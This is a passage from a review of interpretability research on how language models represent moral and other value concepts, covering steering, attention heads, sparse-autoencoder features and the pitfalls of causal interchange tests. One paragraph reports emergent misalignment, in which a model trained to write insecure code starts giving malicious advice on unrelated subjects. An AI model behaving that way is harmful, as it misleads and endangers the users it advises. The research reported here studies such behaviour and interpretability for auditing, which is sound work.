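Setting α to 1 removes the state's component along d, but setting it to 2, which reverses the component, gave more consistent results. In the middle layers of Qwen, the reversal lowered the correlation with people's moral judgements from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. It also raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer and moved grammar marks closer to people's. Ratings of animal sizes stayed about the same. The results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small were consistent with these.

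Oddly, reversing the direction worked better than removing it. Suppose a grammar rating equals g + 0.6m, where g is grammatical quality and m is moral quality. If the direction carried all of the 0.6m, removing it would leave g, and reversing it would give g − 0.6m, which is as confused as before but with the opposite sign. Reversing works best when the direction carries half of the 0.6m, because its 0.3m becomes −0.3m and cancels the other half. The network did confuse the two values, but the improvement suggests that the single direction the tool found captured only part of the moral content that reached the ratings.

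Cho and colleagues also found that the models' projections already overlapped before instruction training. They take this as evidence that learning to predict text is enough to cause the entanglement. In Qwen, the versions before and after instruction training were indistinguishable in the layers that mattered most. But in Mistral Small, the correlations before and after differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for economic value. Two correlations can differ by more than 1 only if they have opposite signs, so instruction training can reverse the sign of the overlap, at least as these vectors measure it.

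### One set of heads for every norm

The ratings don't show which parts of a model handle different kinds of value together. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched for those parts in 14 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of the current one.

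Earlier work had found heads that change a model's answer to prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Such a head could be responding to the moral content, to the judging of conduct by some norm, or simply to the word "morally". To tell these apart, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners, taste, or the quality of evidence. Descriptive pairs compare things, such as harvests after different seasons, without judging conduct.

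Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 met a criterion the researchers had set beforehand. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2.

The measurement reads the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", minus those of 14 disapproving ones. The researchers ran the worse phrase of a pair, but replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and recorded how far the answer moved. They then divided by the total over all heads:

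share of head h on pair i = |effect of h on i| / (sum of |effects| of all heads on i)

The division matters because 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on the descriptive controls that the researchers first used. Comparing raw effects alone would have wrongly suggested that most of the network is devoted to morality.

For each model they chose ten heads on a separate set of prompts, then measured their share on the new pairs. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the heads' share for moral pairs to their share for other norms was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompts left out "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so if anything the heads contributed slightly less to moral verdicts than to verdicts about other norms.

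Replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23 per cent of the preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the others. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgement, removing the same heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

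The heads seem to compute a general verdict of good or bad that covers misfortune as well as misconduct. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs that judge conduct. With the word, the share was about halfway between those for conduct and for things.

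Hidden states also suggest that the networks confuse moral value with other norms. The researchers averaged the difference in hidden states between acceptable and unacceptable phrases, separately for moral pairs and for pairs about other norms. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other. Adding the direction from the other norms shifted all 14 models toward approval of moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases.

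The verdicts come from the probabilities of evaluative words. When models instead chose between two options labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. The instruction-trained models also received plain text without their usual chat format, so the results describe how they complete sentences, which may differ from how they would answer a user.

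### Shared verdicts, separate standards

The models can distinguish moral matters from matters of manners, so their shared heads don't amount to confusion. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

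They also wrote 23 pairs of "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequence. In one pair, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the first version and their own in the second. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin, in which someone else bears the consequence, from hidden states in 90 per cent of cases. Some models also gave the twins different verdicts. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model judged harm to others more severely than the same harm to oneself, and in none did it judge harm to others less severely.

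The information about the standard has only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of eight models, removing the direction associated with moral words, or replacing it with another standard's direction, weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent and had less or no effect on other pairs. A classifier correctly identified the standard from the outputs of the ten shared heads in 83 per cent of cases. It did equally well on ten random heads, so the information is spread widely rather than concentrated in the shared heads.

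Qwen2.5 7B, which both studies include, can name the standard that applies to a phrase, yet its ratings are entangled, with lower grammar marks for immoral content. The test material may explain the difference. In the minimal pairs, the two phrases differ mainly by one standard, so a single scale from bad to good gives the right answer whichever standard it is. In the grammar test, a sentence can be grammatically good but morally bad, or the reverse. If a model combines everything good or bad about a sentence on one scale, it must use the question to filter out what is irrelevant, and weak filtering would produce the marks that Cho and colleagues observed.

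This explanation is untested, but the phrase pairs could test it. For example, "interrupting the speaker to correct a false statistic" is rude but uses evidence well. Researchers could add "is socially" or "is logically" to the phrase, have the model complete each version, and compare its answers with people's. A model with a working filter should call the interruption bad socially and good logically. A model that mixes the standards would give two middling answers or apply the same standard both times.

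### Features that detect the word "morally"

The same study contains a clear case of blur that comes from a tool. Liga and colleagues searched 14 SAE dictionaries, from seven of the models, for features that respond more to the difference within moral pairs than within neutral ones. They found between 37 and 222 per dictionary, and anyone reading the list would take these features for the model's moral concepts. They then swapped the last word of the prompts. The average activity of 91 such features in Llama-3.2-1B was as follows:

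| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Another norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | "typically" or similar | 0.001 |

The features mostly respond to the word "morally". On the new pairs, when both phrases ended in that word, activity on the descriptive phrases was 70 to 99 per cent of the activity on the moral ones. The models name the right standard in more than four out of five answers, which rules out a hopelessly vague concept of morality. But an auditor using these features could conclude that the concept is that vague, because the features respond almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to cruelty to a child.

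Much of the difference came from the choice of comparison. The researchers also selected features that separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms. Every pair in both groups ended in "morally", so the search had to separate them by something other than that word. In 11 dictionaries, these features were only 9 to 40 per cent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones.

Even the better features miss most of what changes between a good and a bad phrase. Write δ for the difference between the hidden states of the two versions, and δ̂ for the difference between their reconstructions. The share of the contrast that a dictionary captures is

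R² = 1 − ‖δ − δ̂‖² / ‖δ‖²

On the original pairs, the score ranged from −0.27 to 0.38 across the 14 dictionaries, with a median of 0.04. A negative value means that predicting no change would have been more accurate. These dictionaries rebuilt each prompt fairly well but lost nearly all of the contrast the researchers wanted to study.

### How distinct are the moral foundations?

Moral values can also blur into each other. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral judgement into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Other psychologists hold that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models without instruction training.

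Yu and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector for each moral foundation from about 200 short scenarios, comparing them with scenarios from the other foundations or with breaches of social convention. To test the vectors on ordinary writing, they projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto them. In all seven base models and for all five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher than posts about social norms at the best layer. They conclude that separate moral directions emerge from predicting text alone, and that later training adjusts these directions but doesn't create them.

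The directions exist, but the separation along them is modest. The measure is the distance between the two sets of scores in units of their spread, and it ran from 0.16 to 0.71. The median was 0.39 for authority, the most distinct foundation, and 0.24 for loyalty, the least. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of s corresponds to an AUROC of

Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For authority this gives 0.61, so a post about authority would outscore a post about social norms only 61 times in 100. Loyalty manages 57, and the best single result, sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, 69. These are results at the layer that separated the posts best. Vectors from tidy scenarios may transfer poorly to Reddit, and a probe fitted to the posts might do much better, so the figures are a lower limit on what the models represent.

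The choice of layer can reverse the result. In a third of the layers of the base Llama 3.1 8B, the typical moral post scored below the social-norm posts, though the vector was meant to score moral posts higher. Instruction training cut that share to 4 per cent. It also made care more distinct in this model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it reduced the separation of all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Which foundations a network blurs therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

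In 68 of 70 cases, adding a moral foundation's vector to a model's hidden state changed its answers to a standard questionnaire on moral foundations in proportion to the amount added. It also changed the models' answers on political ideology, in ways that match the link between conservatism and the foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity in surveys of people. These side effects would count as blur only against a standard that treats politics and morality as unrelated, whereas people connect the two.

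Yu and colleagues also steered with SAE features, adding the ten whose vectors were most similar in direction to the foundation's vector. This worked better than the original vector in 17 of 20 cases. The result is limited evidence that the features are separate moral mechanisms, because adding ten vectors chosen for their similarity to a direction partly rebuilds that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features for care divided into physical suffering and emotional distress, a split that can depend on the size of the dictionary.

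Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty) overlap, and that this overlap appeared early in training, well before the probes reached their final accuracy. The overlap doesn't follow the psychological theory, which puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. It pairs care with sanctity most consistently, although the theory puts them in different groups. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory could not have reached a p-value below 0.10. The overlap may also come from emotional charge rather than anything specifically moral, and Reblitz-Richardson says a control for this still needs to be run.

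### How much blur can crowding cause?

Interference from superposition could blur a network's concepts even if every tool were perfect. For the simplest case its size is easy to work out. Suppose that k other concepts are active at strength 1 and that all directions are random in a space of d dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. The interference adds up k such terms, so its variance is k/d and its standard deviation is

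√(k/d)

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. With 60 concepts active, the noise is √(60/2,304) ≈ 0.16, so an absent concept reads as 0 ± 0.16 and one at full strength reads as 1 ± 0.16. Sixty is a typical limit that researchers set for sparse autoencoders, but nobody knows how many concepts are actually active in the network. If it were 240, the noise would double to 0.32.

Noise of 0.16 is a small problem for a yes-or-no question. With a cut at 0.5, about one absent concept in 1,000 is wrongly detected. But if the concept occurs in only one text in 1,000, about half of all detections are false. Raising the cut to 0.7 reduces false alarms to about 7 in a million but misses 3 per cent of real cases. A neuron's activation function can apply such a cut.

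Crowding affects graded judgements more. If two otherwise unrelated texts contain wrongs with strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, the noise in the difference between their readings is 0.23, so the lesser wrong gets the higher reading about a third of the time. A threshold can't help, since both concepts are present. If a network has to rank harms from a single noisy reading, crowding could make its concept of harm imprecise in the full sense, and this would show in its behaviour.

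Concept directions don't have to be random, however. Training can place two concepts that often occur together at right angles and let concepts that rarely occur together overlap. A network can also combine readings from several tokens. If the other active concepts changed completely from one token to the next, averaging over 16 tokens would cut the noise from 0.16 to 0.04. In real text, the topic carries over between tokens and some of the interference persists too, so averaging would help less.

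Random crowding is also a poor explanation for grammar marks that follow morality. It makes a reading noisy, but each concept contributes very little. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5 7B, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.017. In a regression of Qwen's grammar marks on people's ratings, using the correlations in the table above, morality has about 0.6 times as much weight as grammar. If the two signals were equally strong, the moral direction would need a cosine of 0.6 with the direction the model reads for grammar to produce this weighting, which is 36 times the typical random value.

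If the moral signal is much stronger than the grammatical one, a smaller overlap would be enough, and the confusion would run mostly one way even though the overlap is symmetric. Suppose moral content varies five times as much along its own direction as grammar does along its own, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.12. Morality then adds 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 to the grammar reading, as observed. Grammar adds only 0.12 to a moral reading that varies by 5, or about 2 per cent, which is too little to notice in the ratings. Even so, 0.12 is seven times the typical cosine between random directions.

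If lack of space caused the entanglement, wider models should show less of it. GPT-OSS 20B has 2,880 dimensions and Qwen2.5 72B has 8,192, so with equal numbers of active concepts, GPT-OSS would have about 1.7 times as much interference. Yet morality affects Qwen's ratings of both grammar and price but doesn't affect either rating in GPT-OSS. Cho and colleagues also compared the correlations across models and found that entanglement didn't track model size.

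The overlap that matters for values therefore looks learned. Cho and colleagues suspect it comes from the training text, which uses "good" and other words of praise for deeds, prose and purchases alike, so training does little to push the three kinds of value apart in the model. They also connect the overlap with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. On their account, the bad behaviour spreads because the different kinds of bad were already close together in the hidden states. They have not yet tested this link.

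## Can causal tests tell the two readings apart?

The confusion in Qwen's grammar marks appeared in its ordinary answers. More often, a value concept looks blurry only in the output of a probe or a dictionary, which may differ from what the model uses. Causal tests address this by changing part of a hidden state and checking whether the model's answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model reaches its answer, and the interchange intervention is a standard test of this.

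### One test on a value judgement

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model judges actions by a simple algorithm. It works out whether the action injures someone and whether that person gave permission, then calls the action wrong if there is an injury without permission. To check whether the network has an internal variable for injury, the researcher picks two inputs:

- a base: "Without permission, the nurse straightened the patient's blanket."
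- a source: "With permission, the nurse cut the patient's skin."

The algorithm classifies both the base and the source as acceptable. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves its hidden state at one layer. They then run the model on the base, but at that layer they replace the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the injury variable with the same part from the source, and the later layers continue from the altered state. In the algorithm, this swap combines the source's injury with the base's lack of permission, so it predicts the verdict "wrong".

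Neither sentence gets that verdict on its own, so the researcher can't have produced it by copying the source's answer. If the copied part had encoded both injury and permission, the altered state would describe a cut with permission, and the verdict would still be "acceptable".

The researcher repeats this for many pairs and calculates interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the altered network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. If the pairs cover every combination of injury and permission equally often, the swap changes the algorithm's verdict in only a quarter of them. A model that judges correctly would therefore score 75 per cent even if the copied part had no effect. Against that baseline, a score of 80 per cent would be poor evidence of an injury variable.

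A test for blur needs an injury variable with several levels, such as a scratch, a deep cut and a lost finger. If the network's variable doesn't separate the last two, replacing its value for a deep cut with its value for a lost finger won't make the verdict harsher, and the errors will occur on those pairs. But the same errors would appear if the network separated the two well and the researcher had copied activations from the wrong part of it.

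### How researchers choose the part to copy

A concept rarely sits in a single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that converts a hidden state into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variable. The researcher converts both hidden states, swaps those coordinates and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(variable's coordinates from φ(h_source), all other coordinates from φ(h_base))

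The type of map reflects an assumption about how the network stores concepts. If φ leaves the state unchanged, the variable has to be a group of neurons. If φ is a rotation, the variable can be any direction or flat subspace, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. If φ is itself a neural network, the variable can have almost any shape. For a rotation and a single direction d of length 1, the formula becomes

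h′ = h_base + (d·(h_source − h_base)) d

The usual way to find the map is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains φ until the altered network's answers match the algorithm's. Training on the outcome can exaggerate a concept's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) demonstrates this with movie reviews, measuring how strongly the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B prefers "terrible" to "great" as the next word. Copying the whole final hidden state from one review to another changes this preference exactly as much as swapping the reviews would, because the model's prediction depends only on that state. Copying only the state's component along the direction DAS had learned changed the preference three times as much. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

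Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the total effect, the rest of the state must have an opposing effect of about twice the total. The usual training objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead. A researcher who relied on the larger figure could overestimate how sharply the network separates two judgements.

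### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map is unrestricted, researchers can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that different inputs produce different hidden states, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

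The proof works because a complex enough map can act as a lookup table. Since each hidden state identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's injury value for that input and store it in the coordinates that the researcher swaps. After the swap, the inverse map can output a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. A network that had only memorised the right verdicts could therefore pass the test for injury and permission perfectly without computing either.

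Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read a sentence in which one of two people gives something away, and have to name the other. The algorithm's inner variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100 per cent on models of every size with random weights. The flexible maps also found the algorithm, though with lower accuracy, in the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which never learn the task. A method like this could appear to find a precise concept of harm in a model that has none.

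The results also give some reason to prefer simple maps. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests that linear maps pick up structure that training creates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

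Linear maps can also miss a variable. In another experiment, a three-layer network learned to judge, with more than 99 per cent accuracy, whether two pairs of inputs were either both equal or both unequal. Linear maps found variables for whether each pair was equal in the early layers, but their accuracy dropped in the third, where flexible maps still scored almost perfectly. The third layer may store these variables in a non-linear form that linear maps can't use, or it may no longer contain them and the flexible map may have recomputed them from the remaining information. The accuracy score can't distinguish these possibilities.

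A failed linear test doesn't show that a network's value concept is blurry, and a successful flexible test doesn't show that it is precise. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that with completely unconstrained maps, every network implements every algorithm. They connect this to an older worry, raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object runs almost any program.

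### Can a linear map invent a concept?

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't remove the problem, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later layer reads it. The second would make the model refuse if it rose to 1, but it is 0 for every ordinary input. DAS might choose the direction halfway between them, d = (1, 1)/√2. Copying that direction from a harmful request into a harmless one gives

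(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model refuses. The test suggests that d is the network's harm variable, although the network doesn't use the first coordinate and never changes the second in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a component that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the hidden states passed from layer to layer, which most work on value concepts uses. They also found a direction there that held up. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation affected by the illusion can still be useful because it predicts and controls the model's behaviour, as reported in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025).

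Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader version of the problem in which both directions can be active in ordinary use. With any invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate amounts to

h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w, where r·w = 1

The vector r determines what the intervention reads from the two states, and w determines what it writes. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but other linear maps allow r to read one concept while w changes the output for another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction reliably controls the output. Under stricter conditions, even rotations can produce parasite features.

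Their experiment on sentiment is the closest to a value judgement. Llama 3.1 8B read short reviews, such as one calling a concert impressive and rewarding, and had to say whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They trained a map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, to make the subject of the review control the verdict, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The map worked on nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training. Copying the chosen coordinate from a favourable review of a breakfast into a favourable review of a concert pushed the model towards "negative". On average, such swaps made the target verdict 37 times more likely relative to the other. Copying between two reviews of the same kind also shifted the verdict, though less, so the intervention wasn't clean. Because this kind of test can make food look like the model's concept of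 badness, it needs other evidence alongside it.

Parasite features can also make the tool reading look right when it isn't. A standard benchmark suggests that models add two-digit numbers using a "carry the one" variable. Rotations hadn't found this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map did. Someone could easily conclude that the model had a precise variable all along and the earlier tool was too crude.

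Two checks point the other way. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The same method could also make the "carry" change the sum by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy, though only a change of 10 makes sense. The first check isn't conclusive, because the model may still represent the carry non-linearly and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

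### Which controls catch which mistakes?

The simplest safeguard against an overly flexible map is to report accuracy at several levels of complexity, starting with rotations. A concept that appears only with an eight-layer map is much less convincing than one that a rotation finds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the concept is linear, but they admit that without such a reason there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

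Another safeguard is to run the same method on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Comparing results with those from random weights would have exposed the flexible maps on the Pythia models. It might not expose parasite features, because these exploit directions that training may have created.

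Testing on unseen inputs catches memorisation. The flexible map that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained had low accuracy on names it hadn't seen in training. But the map that linked food to bad reviews also worked on new words, so this test doesn't rule out parasite features. A better control for parasite features is to train the same kind of map on a variable that the model almost certainly doesn't use. If a researcher can make both "the action injures someone" and "the sentence mentions food" control a moral verdict, success with injury is weak evidence that the model uses injury to reach its verdict.

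Researchers should also choose which directions or neurons to test on different data from the data they use to measure the effect. If someone measures 1,000 directions that have no effect, with a typical error of one point each, the best will appear to have an effect of about 3.2 points, which would vanish on new data. Statisticians call using the same data for both steps double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for dealing with the problem, traces concern about it back to the 1940s. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, uses separate groups of 202 questions for development, 298 for checking the method and 1,616 for the final test. The researchers fixed the layer before they saw any test results.

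Some controls are also too easy to pass. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values hardly varied from question to question. The model needed the neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular city. A set of "harm neurons" could pass the comparison with random neurons in the same way, so researchers should also swap in values from other moral questions.

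### Is there one right explanation to find?

Even with perfect controls, several explanations may fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had far more valid explanations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, and these networks may be a better guide to language models.

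Yavuz found something similar in real language models. Each model answered questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' values from the first step often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. In 17 of the 28 questions where this worked, the 12 neurons included two separate groups, either of which could cause the switch by itself. This happened in 13 of 15 questions where the model was less confident and in 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the data, and so calls the pattern exploratory. If it also held for moral judgements, borderline cases would be the most likely to have more than one causal explanation, and those are also the cases where researchers report blur.

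These results support a third position, that a network may have no definite concept of harm for a tool to read well or badly. Smith (2024) argues in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" can be one concept or a collection of breeds, and harm can likewise be one concept or several. A direction's meaning also depends on how the network uses it, which can vary with context.

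Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched many continuations, without storing a reason for the choice. A language model might similarly refuse harmful requests through hundreds of separate reactions, with no variable for harm. A search for that variable would give messy results because the concept would exist only in the pattern of the model's behaviour, not because a tool had distorted a precise concept. The behaviour might still be very precise.

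The position challenges anyone who says that a network "really" has a precise concept but can't say how to read it. It is weaker against claims about behaviour, because whether a model gives a scratch and a lost finger the same verdict doesn't depend on an alignment map. Smith also accepts that networks represent many things explicitly, and the refusal direction is a good candidate for one of them.

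The position also doesn't make all readings equally good. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that explanations help to predict and control behaviour. The map that links food to bad reviews succeeded in the swapping test but does poorly by that standard, because an auditor who used it to monitor sentiment would flag favourable restaurant reviews as negative and miss scathing film reviews.

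### What each reading predicts

The table sets out what researchers should expect to see if the network's concept is blurry, and if the tool is.

| Observation | If the blur is in the network | If the blur is in the tool | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blur shrinks with a better tool | It shrinks to some limit and stops | It keeps shrinking | Partly, because a flexible tool can invent precision |
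| The model's behaviour shows the same confusion | Yes, on the same cases | No, the model's answers are sharper than the reading | Yes |
| People disagree on the same cases | Blur also appears where people agree | Blur also appears where people agree | No |
| A random control reproduces the result | No | Yes | Partly, because it discredits the result without showing that the concept is precise |
| Side effects persist along the manifold | Yes | They shrink or disappear | Yes, if the fitted curve is accurate |
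| Independent tools agree | Yes | Only if the tools share a flaw | Weakly, unless the tools make different assumptions |

Behaviour is the most informative observation, particularly when the model distinguishes cases that the probe doesn't. If a probe gives the deep cut and the lost finger the same score but the model consistently judges the lost finger more harshly, the probe has missed whatever determines the model's judgment. Confused behaviour, as in the models whose grammar scores followed morality, suggests that the blur is in the network, provided that the model understood the question. It doesn't show that the probe found the right variable, since the probe and the model could be confused for different reasons.

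Side effects that persist when steering follows the curve can't be caused by leaving it. They still aren't a sign of blur if people make the same link, as they do between loyalty and conservative politics. Before comparing the two readings, researchers can set aside any blur that appears only where people disagree. They should also exclude any result that a random control reproduces, such as the scores of the partly random dictionaries.

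An improvement from a better tool is stronger evidence if the tool also does better on the trained network than on a random one and fails to find a nonsense variable. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Difference-of-means vectors, linear probes and rotations all look for straight directions, so if a network arranged wrongs along a half circle, all three could blur the two gravest in the same way. Agreement between a linear probe and the model's answers on new cases would be harder to explain by a shared flaw.
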